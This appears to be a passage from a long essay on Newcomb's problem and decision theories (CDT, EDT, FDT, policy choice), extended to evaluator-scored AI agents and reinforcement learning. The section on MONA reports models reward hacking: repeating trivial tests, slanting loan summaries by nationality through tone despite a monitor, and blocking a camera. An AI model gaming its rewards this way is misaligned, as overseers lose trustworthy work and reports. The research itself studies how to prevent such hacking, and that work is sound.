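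Someone who compares policies can still use dominance reasoning. If the states are "the predictor is right about how she would respond to a full box" and "he is wrong", the second policy weakly dominates the first, and the fourth weakly dominates the third. Neither the second nor the fourth dominates the other, so she needs the probabilities, which favor the second. A causal theorist will object that this comparison suits someone choosing before the prediction. Once the predictor has acted, her response to a full box helps determine whether he was right, so these states fail the causal condition.

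The exact rule for filling the box matters. In an older version by Gibbard and Harper, the predictor forecasts how many boxes the agent will take. The third policy would make any forecast wrong, and the second would make any forecast right. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, bars agents with the third policy from playing and supposes that a stingy predictor leaves the box empty for agents with the second. Under those rules, only the first policy earns the million.

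Many people find it absurd to leave visible money behind, but they often give the opposite answer in a case named after Parfit. A driver finds a traveler dying in the desert and offers to take her to town if she will pay him $1,000 on arrival. He can usually tell whether she would pay. Once she is in town, keeping the money leaves her $1,000 better off, but drivers usually abandon travelers who would keep it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that paying the driver corresponds to taking only one box after seeing that it is full. They suggest that people judge the cases differently partly because cheating a rescuer seems wrong. If so, the intuition that she should pay may come from gratitude and give little support to choosing by policy.

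The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, reports that many one-boxers among his students accepted, after some discussion, that their argument also favors taking one box when both boxes are transparent. They thought that committing to one box would make the million likely, and they were not evidentialists.

### Binding oneself in advance

Almost everyone agrees that an agent who knows about the game before the predictor acts should irrevocably commit to taking one box if she can. CDT recommends this too, because the commitment would influence the prediction. It is harder to say what an agent should do if she has made no such commitment.

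Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that a decision theory is not at fault if it leads to disaster only for agents who cannot bind themselves. In one of their cases, dominance reasoning goes wrong without a predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, the first half of the apple, the second a quarter, and so on. He offers them to Eve faster and faster, so that he has offered every piece within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, and each piece is worth its share of that. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she loses her place in Eden, a loss she values at 10.

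Suppose that Eve's decision about one piece neither influences nor indicates her decisions about the others. Then taking that piece cannot change whether she takes finitely or infinitely many, and it makes her better off by the size of the piece, whatever she does with the rest. She reasons this way about every piece, so she takes them all and ends up with −9. Refusing every piece would have left her at 0, and stopping after the first hundred would have brought her almost 1. If she could bind herself at the start, CDT and EDT would both let her choose a finite number of pieces.

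Meacham does not accept that this excuses the theories. To say that Eve would have been fine with an extra option is to say that she would have been fine in a different situation. He would accept the excuse if no theory could avoid the result without binding, but he describes one that can. His "cohesive" decision theory tells an agent to do what she would have bound herself to do. It evaluates a strategy *s*, which covers every decision problem she might face, by

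Σ P₀(*w* : *s*) × *u*₀(*w*).

The sum runs over the possible worlds *w*. P₀(*w* : *s*) is the probability she *initially* gave *w* on the supposition that she follows *s*, and *u*₀(*w*) is how much she initially valued *w*. She needs no willpower or earlier plan to follow this theory, because it is a rule for choosing her present act.

Evidentialists also need something like policy choice. In an example by Arntzenius, the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it. If she will win, betting on the Red Sox pays more, and if she will lose, it costs less, so EDT recommends the Red Sox either way. Over the ten games, she would lose $7 on average by following EDT and gain $7 on average by always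 betting on the Yankees. An evidentialist who chose a policy before hearing from the predictor would choose the Yankees.

The causal and evidential versions of cohesive decision theory can recommend different choices. Meacham notes that a causal theorist who could bind herself would still take both boxes if the predictor had acted before she was born, because her commitment would come too late to affect the prediction. The causal version of his theory also recommends taking both boxes in this case, but the evidential version recommends taking only one, because her strategy is evidence of the prediction no matter when the predictor made it.

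Meacham considers the objection that someone shouldn't be guided by probabilities she no longer accepts. He replies that the strategy itself can prescribe different acts as she learns more, so her evidence still matters. He adds that calling these acts unreasonable by her current probabilities assumes that the standard theory is correct. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but support for his theory still depends on whether its verdicts seem right, and people disagree about those.

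### Spohn's causal argument for one box

Wolfgang Spohn was a two-boxer for decades, until the two-boxers' complaint that irrationality is rewarded began to sound self-pitying to him. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), he argues that causal decision theorists should take one box. His argument depends on separating the decision from the act.

He starts with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist will pay the agent $10,000 if a brain scan at midnight tonight shows that she intends to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make her ill for a few hours, and she may keep the money whether or not she drinks it. At noon she will have nothing to gain by drinking, so not drinking is the dominant act. If she foresees this, it seems she cannot form the intention.

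Spohn replies that the scientist is asking for a decision before midnight. A real decision includes a refusal to reconsider, and it causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. The agent should therefore compare the effects of deciding to drink ($10,000 and a few hours of sickness) with those of deciding not to. CDT favors deciding to drink, and at noon she drinks without reconsidering.

Applied to Newcomb's problem, the argument has this structure:

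1. The prediction is correlated with the act, and neither causes the other, so they have a common cause.
2. The common cause may be the agent's own decision, if she made it early enough for the predictor to detect.
3. Deciding on one box then makes the million likely. With a 90% predictor, this decision is worth $900,000 and the decision to take both is worth $101,000.

This is consistent with causal dominance, because the contents of the box causally depend on an early decision. Eells had also assumed a common cause, but he placed it before the decision, where the agent cannot affect it. Spohn still rejects purely evidential reasoning. If a gene causes both smoking and cancer, he would let the smoker smoke. But if the desire to smoke itself caused cancer by some separate route, he would advise her not to have the desire.

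The second step is the difficult one, since Nozick's agent seems to start deliberating only once the boxes are in front of her. Spohn suggests that she may have been committed to taking one box all along without thinking about it, much as people believe there are no polar bears in Africa before anyone asks them. He concedes this may be the weak part of his account.

Schwarz is willing to suppose that ideally rational agents could bind themselves, but denies that this makes one-boxing a rational choice. An agent who has bound herself carries out her plan like an automaton, so she makes no decision when the time comes. Like Parfit, Schwarz separates a useful disposition from a rational act. If an agent is still undecided when she reaches the boxes, her decision comes too late to cause the prediction, so Spohn's argument gives her no reason to take only one box.

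### Timeless and functional decision theory

In *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), Yudkowsky proposed a theory meant to cover the undecided agent too. He argued that she should treat her decision as the result of a computation. If the predictor has modeled that computation accurately, his forecast depends on the same result, no matter when he made the forecast.

Altair (2013), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, explains the idea with two calculating machines. Mayan engineers and Chinese mapmakers, who have never had any contact, each build a machine that multiplies correctly, and both enter 758,439 × 990,452. An observer who hasn't worked out the product thinks the third digit is equally likely to be odd or even. If she then sees that the Chinese machine shows an odd digit, she should be practically certain that the Mayan one does too. An ordinary causal diagram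 of the machines cannot justify this inference, because once she knows how both are built, no physical common cause connects their outputs. The diagram needs another variable for the product itself, with an arrow to each machine. Timeless decision theory adds such variables and treats the result of the agent's own decision procedure as one of them.

Yudkowsky and Soares developed this into functional decision theory (FDT). Let *V* be the payoff and *x* what the agent has observed, and let "do" mark an intervention, as in Pearl's work. Leaving out the symbols for her model of the world, the two theories choose the act *a* that maximizes:

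- CDT: E(*V* | do(act = *a*), observation = *x*)
- FDT: E(*V* | do(FDT(*x*) = *a*))

FDT(*x*) stands for the output of her decision procedure when she has observed *x*. CDT's formula intervenes on a physical act, while FDT's intervenes on the output of the procedure and so changes everything that depends on that output, including any accurate model of it that the predictor has. CDT also takes what she has seen as settled, while FDT uses it only to select which output to vary.

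In the transparent case, an agent who sees a full box varies FDT(full). Let *q* be the probability that she would take both boxes on seeing the large one empty. With the 90% predictor:

- FDT(full) = one box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × *q* × $1,000 = $900,000 + $100*q*
- FDT(full) = both: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × *q* × $1,000 = $100,100 + $900*q*

She takes one box, although she can see that the million is there. If she sees an empty box, she varies FDT(empty), which does not affect the prediction, so she takes both. These two choices make up the second policy in the table, which has the highest payoff. Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a formulation in which the agent chooses a whole policy at once, but they think the difference matters only in some problems with several agents.

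FDT differs from EDT. Under FDT, a person may smoke even if a gene causes both smoking and cancer, because the gene does not model her decision. In another case, a predictor knows whether a woman's house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. He sends her a letter only if exactly one of two things is true: the house is free of termites and she will pay him $1,000 on reading it, or the house has termites and she will not pay. Under EDT, she should pay when she gets the letter, since paying is then certain evidence that the house has no termites. Under CDT and FDT, she should refuse, because paying would not affect whether the house has termites.

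Yudkowsky and Soares argue that causal theorists can't appeal to dominance as a neutral principle, because every way of working out what would happen if the agent acted differently has its own version of dominance. They compare holding the prediction fixed while changing the act to imagining that a working calculator shows the wrong sum while arithmetic stays the same. If an accurate prediction varies with the output of the agent's procedure, one-boxing is better. They are right that causal dominance depends on a view about which facts to hold fixed. But causal theorists have a reason for choosing those facts, since nothing the agent can now do will affect them.

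### Money the agent can see

That reason seems strongest when the agent can see what she is giving up. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this consequence even for blackmail. A blackmailer has a program that will publish information costing the agent $1,000,000 unless the agent pays $1,000. The blackmailer starts the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay. If she wrongly targets a fraction *e* of the people who would refuse, a policy of refusing costs $1,000,000 × *e* on average and a policy of paying costs $1,000. FDT therefore recommends paying when *e* is above one in a thousand and refusing when it is below, even if the agent has already received the blackmail letter and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake.

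The philosopher William MacAskill gave a starker example in a 2019 critique of FDT. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will kill her if she takes it, and the right one costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because he expected her to take the right box, and he makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. Under FDT, she should take the left box. People with that policy nearly always find no bomb there and save $100, but she can see that this time there is one.

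The blog post *A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems* replies that the bomb only raises the stakes, which can be done against CDT too. CDT would have an agent take both boxes for one extra cent when the other box might hold eternal bliss. The post compares MacAskill's case to "counterfactual mugging", in which a predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails he asks the agent for, say, $100, and on heads he gives her $10,000 if he predicts that she would have paid on tails. Being someone who pays is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 on average, but an agent who has seen tails can only lose by paying. The post concludes that an act certain to have bad consequences can be rational if it is part of an advantageous plan, and that we should give up dominance.

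Yudkowsky and Soares also appeal to commitment. CDT would tell an agent to bind herself to the policy beforehand if she could, and they find it strange for a theory to advise people to stop following that theory in future. They ask whether a parent who believed in CDT should hide the textbooks on it from his daughter, since she would end up richer if she followed another theory. Parfit would answer that a parent can want a child to have a profitable disposition without thinking that every act it produces is rational.

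Another reply is that CDT also involves impossible suppositions. In a deterministic world an agent can perform only one act, yet CDT requires her to imagine performing the others. But she does not yet know which act she will perform, whereas an FDT agent who can see that the box is full must base her choice partly on a situation in which it is empty.

### Which systems run the same algorithm

An agent using FDT needs to know which things depend on its decision procedure. MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about this. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one would not. Whether the two run the same algorithm seems to depend on what the minus sign means to their users. If so, FDT's recommendations could depend on how someone chooses to interpret a machine.

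He also points out that a predictor might go by nationality, because Scots tend to take one box and the English two. The forum post *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* replies that this prediction doesn't depend on the agent's procedure, so FDT recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does. The reply is consistent, but it weakens the appeal to wealth. If this predictor is also right 90% of the time whichever choice the agent makes, one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000, as before. A defender of FDT then has to say, as two-boxers do, that the one-boxers are rich because of something they cannot change.

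The dependence does not have to be exact. As in Sjölander's comparison, a difference of more than 0.001 in the probability of the million is enough to favor one box, so even a rough model of the agent's reasoning is sufficient. But it is hard to say how large the difference is, because this requires asking what would follow if a procedure had a different output. That is like asking what would follow if 6,288 + 1,048 were not 7,336. Yudkowsky and Soares call this a technical problem, since mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved statements that may turn out to be contradictory. They admit, however, that nobody has a satisfactory method, and that finding one is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Until someone finds one, FDT gives clear advice only where people already agree about what depends on what.

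### Which problems count

Daniel Hintze's thesis *Problem Class Dominance in Predictive Dilemmas* (2014) uses dominance to compare decision theories across problems, instead of actions within a single problem. One theory dominates another over a class of problems if it does well wherever the other does and also does well on some problems where the other does badly. Hintze measures success by expected utility before the agent enters the problem. He argues that timeless decision theory dominates CDT and EDT, and that updateless decision theory dominates timeless decision theory. Updateless decision theory evaluates policies by the probabilities the agent had before observing anything.

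This measure favors the policy view from the start. It scores a policy by its value in advance, which is what its supporters say an agent should maximize and what Parfit would deny. The result also depends on which problems are in the class. Schwarz describes a game called Newcomb's Revenge, with the usual two boxes. This time a demon has filled the opaque box only if she expects the agent to take *both* boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. Everyone should take both boxes in the new game, since what they do there makes no difference to the demon. With a demon who is right 90% of the time, the expected payoffs are:

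| What the agent would do in Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| Take both boxes | $101,000 | $901,000 |

Neither disposition dominates. Someone equally likely to meet either game would do slightly better, by $500 on average, as a two-boxer.

Yudkowsky and Soares would exclude this game. They claim only that FDT does best in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on what the agent does in the problem at hand. The demon rewards behavior in a different problem. Schwarz sees no difference in fairness, since each predictor pays people for a disposition. It is hard to say where one problem ends and another begins. An agent who finds the large transparent box empty has lost the million because of what she would have done in a situation she never reached, and that situation could also count as a different problem.

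Fairness also has no exact definition yet. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone who owns a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on actions, but the FDT agent can never escape it, while other people can. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the game unfair to the FDT agent but do not know how to state the reason in general terms.

A commenter on Schwarz's post offers a more practical defense: people often decide whether to trust others by judging their character, which resembles Newcomb's problem, while vengeful demons are rare. Schwarz answers that real people also care about fairness, reputation and one another, so fewer everyday situations may resemble Newcomb's problem than you would expect from their payoffs alone. Settling this would take evidence about how often each type of problem arises. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory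 in an Evolutionary Environment*, simulated the theories competing in an evolving population and reports that FDT also does well in classical games. The results of such a simulation still depend on which games the programmer includes.

Being good at prediction can be a disadvantage in bargaining. The forum post *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a game in which two players each name a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they named. Otherwise, both get nothing. Player B predicts perfectly, and A knows this, so A can name 9 and expect B to foresee it and settle for 1. B would do better with a policy of always naming 5, if A knew about it and responded to it. But A could adopt a policy of naming 9 regardless, and if both players kept to their policies, neither would get anything.

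## Agents scored by an evaluator, from 2014

A person in Newcomb's problem wants the money, so the payoff table shows what she is trying to maximize. But an artificial agent's designer may care about money while the agent does whatever it expects to earn the highest score from an evaluator, which may be a person or another program. An act that dominates in money may therefore not dominate in score.

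In 2014 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed building *approval-directed* agents, which take the action they expect an evaluator to rate most highly. A chess program of this type would play the moves its evaluator considers good, even if better ones exist. Christiano wanted the evaluator to judge each action without seeing its results. One advantage, he claimed, was that designers would not have to commit the agent permanently to one decision theory, because the evaluator's ratings could determine which one it follows.

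Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, works out when this is true. He intends the approval-directed agent to model reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards. The evaluator takes the place of the rule that assigns the rewards.

### Two decision theories in one system

Oesterheld's causal model has five parts:

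- the agent's act, *A*;
- the history of the world, *H*, which includes past events that influence the act and later events that the act influences;
- an observation, *O*, through which the evaluator sees some of that history;
- private information, *E*, about how to calculate the score, such as values of the designer that the agent's program cannot represent;
- the score, *R*, which depends on *A*, *O* and *E*.

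In Newcomb's problem, the past includes the state of the agent's program when the predictor examined it, and that state influences both the act and the prediction.

Let *U* be what the designer values, here the money won. The evaluator knows everything the agent knows, and its score is an estimate of *U*. It can calculate this estimate in two ways, where the small letters stand for the particular act, observation and private information:

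- Conditional expectation: *R* = E(*U* | *a*, *o*, *e*)
- Causal expectation: *R* = E(*U* | do(*a*), *o*, *e*)

If the evaluator knows only the act, these become E(*U* | *a*) and E(*U* | do(*a*)). Under the first formula, the evaluator treats the act as evidence and updates its beliefs about everything correlated with it, including the prediction. Under the second, it treats the act as an intervention, which has its usual effects but is not evidence about what came before. The probability that the opaque box is full is therefore the same for every act the evaluator scores.

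These are the formulas of EDT and CDT, but the evaluator uses them to grade an act the agent has already performed. The agent can also follow either theory when choosing the act. It may maximize E(*R* | *a*), the score it expects given the act, or E(*R* | do(*a*)), the score it expects the act to bring about. The system thus contains two decision theories, the evaluator's and the agent's, which may conflict.

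An evaluator who believes in CDT still agrees, once the agent has taken both boxes, that the opaque box was probably empty. Conditional expectation therefore gives her the most accurate estimate of the money won. She thinks no one should choose by that estimate, but the agent chooses by its score, so accurate scores may lead it to a choice she considers irrational. The alternative is to give scores she knows are inaccurate. Oesterheld suggests that she might prefer this, since getting the agent to choose correctly is arguably her main goal.

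### When the evaluator sees the money

Suppose the evaluator counts the money after the agent has opened the boxes. If it finds $1,000, the score is 1,000 under either formula, because the evaluator learns nothing more about the amount from the agent's act. The table of scores is then identical to the table of money, so two-boxing strictly dominates. A CDT agent takes both boxes, while an EDT agent takes one because it expects a score of 900,000 from one box and 101,000 from two.

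The evaluator doesn't have to see the money itself. Oesterheld requires only that it observe enough for the act to make no further difference to its estimate, under either formula:

E(*U* | *a*, *o*, *e*) = E(*U* | *o*, *e*) = E(*U* | do(*a*), *o*, *e*).

Take an agent that follows CDT and an evaluator that uses conditional expectation. The proof that the agent's theory prevails goes as follows:

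1. The agent values an act at E(*R* | do(*a*)).
2. The score is E(*U* | *a*, *o*, *e*). The agent doesn't yet know *o* and *e*, so it averages this over their possible values, weighted by P(*o*, *e* | do(*a*)).
3. By the condition above, E(*U* | do(*a*), *o*, *e*) can replace E(*U* | *a*, *o*, *e*) in that average.
4. The average of an estimate over everything the estimator might learn equals the estimate without that information. (This is the law of total expectation.) The result is E(*U* | do(*a*)).

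The agent therefore ranks acts just as CDT would if the agent cared directly about the money. If it follows EDT instead, the weights in step 2 become P(*o*, *e* | *a*), and a similar argument gives E(*U* | *a*) whichever formula the evaluator uses.

### When the evaluator sees only the act

Now suppose the evaluator never learns how much the agent won. In Oesterheld's version, someone covertly invests the winnings in whatever the agent is supposed to promote. He also mentions agents whose decisions are correlated with those of other agents in distant parts of the world, where the evaluator might never see the results.

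The evaluator knows that the predictor is right 90% of the time. If it uses conditional expectation, it gives 900,000 for taking one box and 101,000 for taking both. These were averages for the person in front of the boxes, who might win much more or much less. For this agent they are the scores it will actually receive, whatever is in the opaque box:

| Score | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
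|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 900,000 | 900,000 |
| Take both boxes | 101,000 | 101,000 |

One-boxing strictly dominates in this table. The columns also meet the causal condition, since the agent cannot affect the prediction. An agent that follows CDT therefore takes one box. It doesn't have to treat its act as evidence, because the act causes the score.

If the evaluator uses causal expectation, it applies one probability *q* that the box is full to both acts. With *q* at one half, it gives 500,000 for one box and 501,000 for two. Two-boxing scores 1,000 higher for any *q*, so even an agent that follows EDT takes both boxes. (The evaluator then reports 501,000 although, having seen the agent take both, it expects the winnings to be only $101,000.)

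For an agent that follows CDT and an evaluator that uses conditional expectation, the general proof is:

1. The agent values an act at E(*R* | do(*a*)).
2. The score depends only on the act and on the evaluator's private information, which is unrelated to the act. Since the act and the score have no common cause, setting the act changes the expected score exactly as observing it does. By one of Pearl's rules for "do", E(*R* | do(*a*)) = E(*R* | *a*).
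3. The score is E(*U* | *a*, *e*), so E(*R* | *a*) is the average of this over the possible values of *e*.
4. By the law of total expectation, that average is E(*U* | *a*).

The agent therefore acts as EDT recommends with respect to the money, although it follows CDT with respect to the score. The agent's own decision theory makes no difference because, when the act is connected to the score only by influencing it, both theories recommend the same way of maximizing the score (step 2).

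Oesterheld proves a result for each of the eight combinations:

| What the evaluator sees | Agent's theory | Evaluator's theory | Resulting behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| The money | CDT | EDT | CDT: both boxes |
| The money | CDT | CDT | CDT: both boxes |
| The money | EDT | EDT | EDT: one box |
| The money | EDT | CDT | EDT: one box |
| Only the act | CDT | EDT | EDT: one box |
| Only the act | CDT | CDT | CDT: both boxes |
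| Only the act | EDT | EDT | EDT: one box |
| Only the act | EDT | CDT | CDT: both boxes |

### Dominance in money and dominance in score

To apply the dominance principle to an agent scored by an evaluator, we have to use a table of payoffs in whatever the agent is trying to maximize. Two-boxing always dominates in money. It also dominates in score if the evaluator counts the money or uses causal expectation, but one-boxing dominates in score if the evaluator sees only the act and uses conditional expectation.

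This doesn't show that one-boxers were right about the original problem. The agent that takes one box for a score of 900,000 still leaves $1,000 behind, and a designer who believes in causal dominance can object that the evaluator rewards it for wasting money. Unlike Newcomb's predictor, this evaluator gives its reward after the act and because of it, so a causal theorist in the agent's position has no objection to earning it. But whoever writes the scoring formula still has to choose between E(*U* | *a*) and E(*U* | do(*a*)), and the arguments for each are the same as before.

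Christiano's claim about leaving the decision theory to the evaluator therefore holds if the evaluator sees only the act. Oesterheld concludes that designers who want to leave the theory to the evaluator must have it score the act before it observes anything new about the world. The scores will then be less accurate, which may slow the agent's learning. If the evaluator is to judge by both the act and the results, the designer must make sure that the agent and the evaluator follow the same decision theory.

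Oesterheld does not work out any of these mixed cases, but a simple one shows how far apart the two theories' influence can be. Suppose that a random check reveals the money to the evaluator with probability *s*, and that otherwise it scores the act by conditional expectation. An agent that follows CDT gains 1,000 by taking both boxes if the check happens and loses 799,000 if it doesn't. It prefers both boxes when

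1,000*s* > 799,000(1 − *s*)

*s* > 0.99875.

So the agent takes one box unless the evaluator is almost certain to check. If the theories are reversed, so that the agent follows EDT and the evaluator uses causal expectation, one-boxing gains 799,000 on average if the check happens and loses 1,000 if it doesn't. The agent then takes one box whenever *s* exceeds 0.00125. With these payoffs, the agent nearly always takes one box if either it or the evaluator uses an evidential formula. The calculation would be harder if the evaluator's reading of the money were unreliable and the evaluator used the agent's act to interpret that reading.

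### What the proofs assume

The assumption that the evaluator knows everything the agent knows is a strong one. Suppose the agent looks inside the opaque box before choosing and sees that it is empty, but the evaluator doesn't know this. The evaluator would still give a score of 900,000 for taking only that box. The agent would earn a high score but get no money, when it could have gotten $1,000.

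Oesterheld also considers only single decisions, and he assumes the agent already has a model of the world. He therefore leaves open which decision theory, if any, a program acquires through reinforcement learning.

The law of total expectation applies only if the agent and the evaluator both calculate some kind of expected utility. So the proofs don't automatically extend to theories such as Buchak's, in which an agent gives extra weight to bad outcomes.

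Ordinary causal models cannot represent the connection between two copies of a program. Oesterheld says that his results carry over to versions of CDT that modify the causal model to include this connection, as timeless decision theory does. The results would then show whether the agent's or the evaluator's version of the theory prevails, but not which version is correct.

### An evaluator that sets the stakes in advance

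Oesterheld's evaluator scores the act after the agent performs it. An evaluator with a good model of the agent could also use that model before the agent acts, to decide how many points the agent can earn. The act cannot influence that decision, so the evaluator is then in the same position as Newcomb's predictor.

Consider an invented example with the usual numbers. An evaluator assigns the agent either a large task worth 1,000,000 points or a small one worth nothing. On either task the agent can use a shortcut that adds 1,000 points. The evaluator assigns the large task only if it predicts that the agent would not use the shortcut there, and it is right 90% of the time. The agent knows which task it has when it chooses:

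| Score | Agent has the large task | Agent has the small task |
|---|---|---|
| Do not use the shortcut | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Use the shortcut | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

The shortcut dominates in score, so the conflict remains when scores replace money. The example has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, so CDT and EDT both recommend the shortcut. But agents that would use it only on the small task score far higher on average (900,100 against 101,000).

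The dispute over whether to choose acts or policies therefore applies unchanged to an agent that already has its task. But when the agent is a program, somebody else often chooses its policy in advance. If a designer does this before the evaluator makes its forecast, her choice can cause the agent to get the large task, so even under CDT she should give it the better policy.

The evaluator also decides what earns points, which Nozick's predictor cannot do. If it deducted more than 1,000 points for using the shortcut, leaving the shortcut alone would dominate, and the evaluator would not need to forecast anything. But it can deduct those points only if it can detect the shortcut, and forecasts are most useful when it cannot.

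Oesterheld allows the "act" in his model to be a policy, so a designer could also have a second evaluator score whole policies. If this evaluator used conditional expectation, it would give 900,100 to the policy of using the shortcut only on the small task, and even an agent that follows CDT would choose that policy. If it used causal expectation and the forecast came before the agent chose its policy, always using the shortcut would score higher than that policy by 1,000 times the probability that the agent has the large task. Oesterheld notes that some authors consider the difference between choosing policies and choosing acts crucial, but he does not analyze it.

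### Scores from predicted and observed results: MONA

Whether an evaluator scores an act by its predicted or its observed results also matters in training real systems, for a reason unrelated to Newcomb's problem. A program may earn a high reward in a way its designer would not want, which researchers call *reward hacking*. If the reward depends on what happens later, an early act can set up a hack that the program completes several steps afterwards. In *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed a training method to prevent this.

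Let *r*ᵢ be the reward at step *i* of a task with *T* steps. The two methods train the program to choose its act at that step so as to maximize:

- Ordinary reinforcement learning: *r*ᵢ + *r*ᵢ₊₁ + … + *r*_T (sometimes with less weight on later rewards)
- MONA: *r*ᵢ + approvalᵢ

The approval is the evaluator's estimate of how useful the act will be for the rest of the task, and it must not depend on what happens next. Farquhar and colleagues use a causal diagram to prove that a program trained this way has an incentive to influence its current situation and reward but not later ones. The program can still gain by misleading the evaluator about the current step.

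In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The evaluator rewarded tests for being correct but not for being thorough. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write the same easy test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only a list already in order, and its "solution" returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but did better on a separate set of good tests. Ordinary training encourages easy tests because the rewards for the code also count toward the test-writing step. MONA excludes those later rewards from what the model maximizes when it writes the tests.

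A second experiment used artificial loan applications. The model wrote a summary of each application that left out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application based on the summary. A correct decision earned 1 and an incorrect one −1. In the data, the applicant's cash flow indicated the correct decision 70% of the time, and nationality indicated it every time. The best possible average score without using nationality was therefore 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Under ordinary training, the model exceeded this by making its summaries sound more negative for applicants of one nationality. With MONA, it scored about 0.4, and changing the stated nationality had little effect on its decisions.

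The first model kept nationality out of its wording and conveyed it through tone, both when a monitor penalized any mention of it and when the researchers accidentally rewarded such mentions. They suspect that earlier training had already made the model reluctant to mention nationality, so it may not have been hiding its reasoning from the monitor.

Farquhar and colleagues then changed how they calculated approval in the loan experiment. They gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model, let the copy make the loan decision, and used the resulting reward as the approval for the summary. The hack came back, and the model being trained learned to slant its summaries so that the copy's decisions depended on nationality. Ignoring later rewards no longer helped, because the approval already included the result of the later decision.

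There are many possibilities between a pure prediction and a full observation. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

1. The evaluator predicts how it would finish the task itself, and approves of acts that would help it do so.
2. The evaluator predicts how useful the act will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what the agent does next. The main experiments used this method.
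3. The evaluator relies on a better predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team.
4. The evaluator finishes the task, in a simulation or in reality, and judges the act by the result.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulation, and the evaluator judges the act by the result.
6. The agent finishes the task in reality, and the evaluator calculates approval as ordinary reinforcement learning would. MONA then has no benefit.

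The third method shows that prediction does not by itself make an evaluator safe. Traders in a market on the loan decisions might notice the slanted tone, predict a high reward and so raise the approval, even though nobody has observed a result. An evaluator has to predict what the designer values, because an accurate forecast of a faulty reward has the same fault as the reward.

In Oesterheld's terms, the second method resembles an evaluator that sees only the act, and the sixth resembles one that counts the money. If a MONA agent faced a Newcomb problem, how its evaluator estimated usefulness would matter more than the agent's own decision theory. The experiments don't test this because they contain no predictor.

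Training with MONA, which scores actions by their predicted results, prevents a program from learning harmful strategies that its evaluator cannot understand, but it also rules out good ones. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a 2016 move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, but proposed it for much more capable ones.

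The method also depends on the quality of the approval. In a third experiment, a program had to push one box into a hole on a small grid. A camera ended the game when it saw a box go in, but the program could block the camera and collect a reward for each box. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from the original researchers' released data, that the program did this 91.5% of the time under ordinary training. With MONA, it never did this and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. The approval came from a perfect solution to the intended task, which a real evaluator would not have.

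Heath tried replacing it with approval from a simple program trained on examples. In the best run, the agent still didn't hack, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack, so we can't tell from these runs whether learned approval would remain safe with more training.

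## Learning agents whose rewards depend on their policy, from 2021

Oesterheld's proofs about evaluators describe an agent that already has a model of its situation and a decision theory for using it. A program trained by reinforcement learning often starts with neither and learns to favor acts that have brought high rewards. This can go wrong against a predictor, because the reward for an act may depend on how often the program performs it. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues worked out what such learning can lead to.

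They give the example of a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers can't tell which it has chosen, so they treat the car the same way every day. Suppose a trial finds that careful days bring fewer accidents, and that this outweighs the longer journeys. The manufacturer then makes all its cars careful. But once drivers learn that these cars rarely take risks, they cut in front of them and deny them right of way. Journeys take much longer than they did on the trial's careful days, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The trial compared the two styles correctly for a car that mixed them, but the manufacturer then adopted a different policy.

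### A Newcomb problem for learners

In a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, the current state and the agent's act determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. Bell and colleagues introduced the *Newcomblike decision process*, in which these probabilities also depend on the agent's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses its acts. Unlike most models in game theory, this one doesn't assume that anyone responds rationally to the policy. Human drivers, for instance, may have only a rough idea of how self-driving cars behave.

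Their version of Newcomb's problem has a single state. The transparent box is worth 5, and the opaque box is worth 10 or nothing. If the agent takes one box with probability *p*, the opaque box is full with probability *p*. The average rewards are:

- One box: 10*p*
- Two boxes: 5 + 10*p*

Two-boxing is therefore 5 better at every *p*. But the policy as a whole earns

*p* × 10*p* + (1 − *p*)(5 + 10*p*) = 5 + 5*p*,

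which is highest when *p* is 1. An agent that always takes one box earns 10, and an agent that always takes both earns 5.

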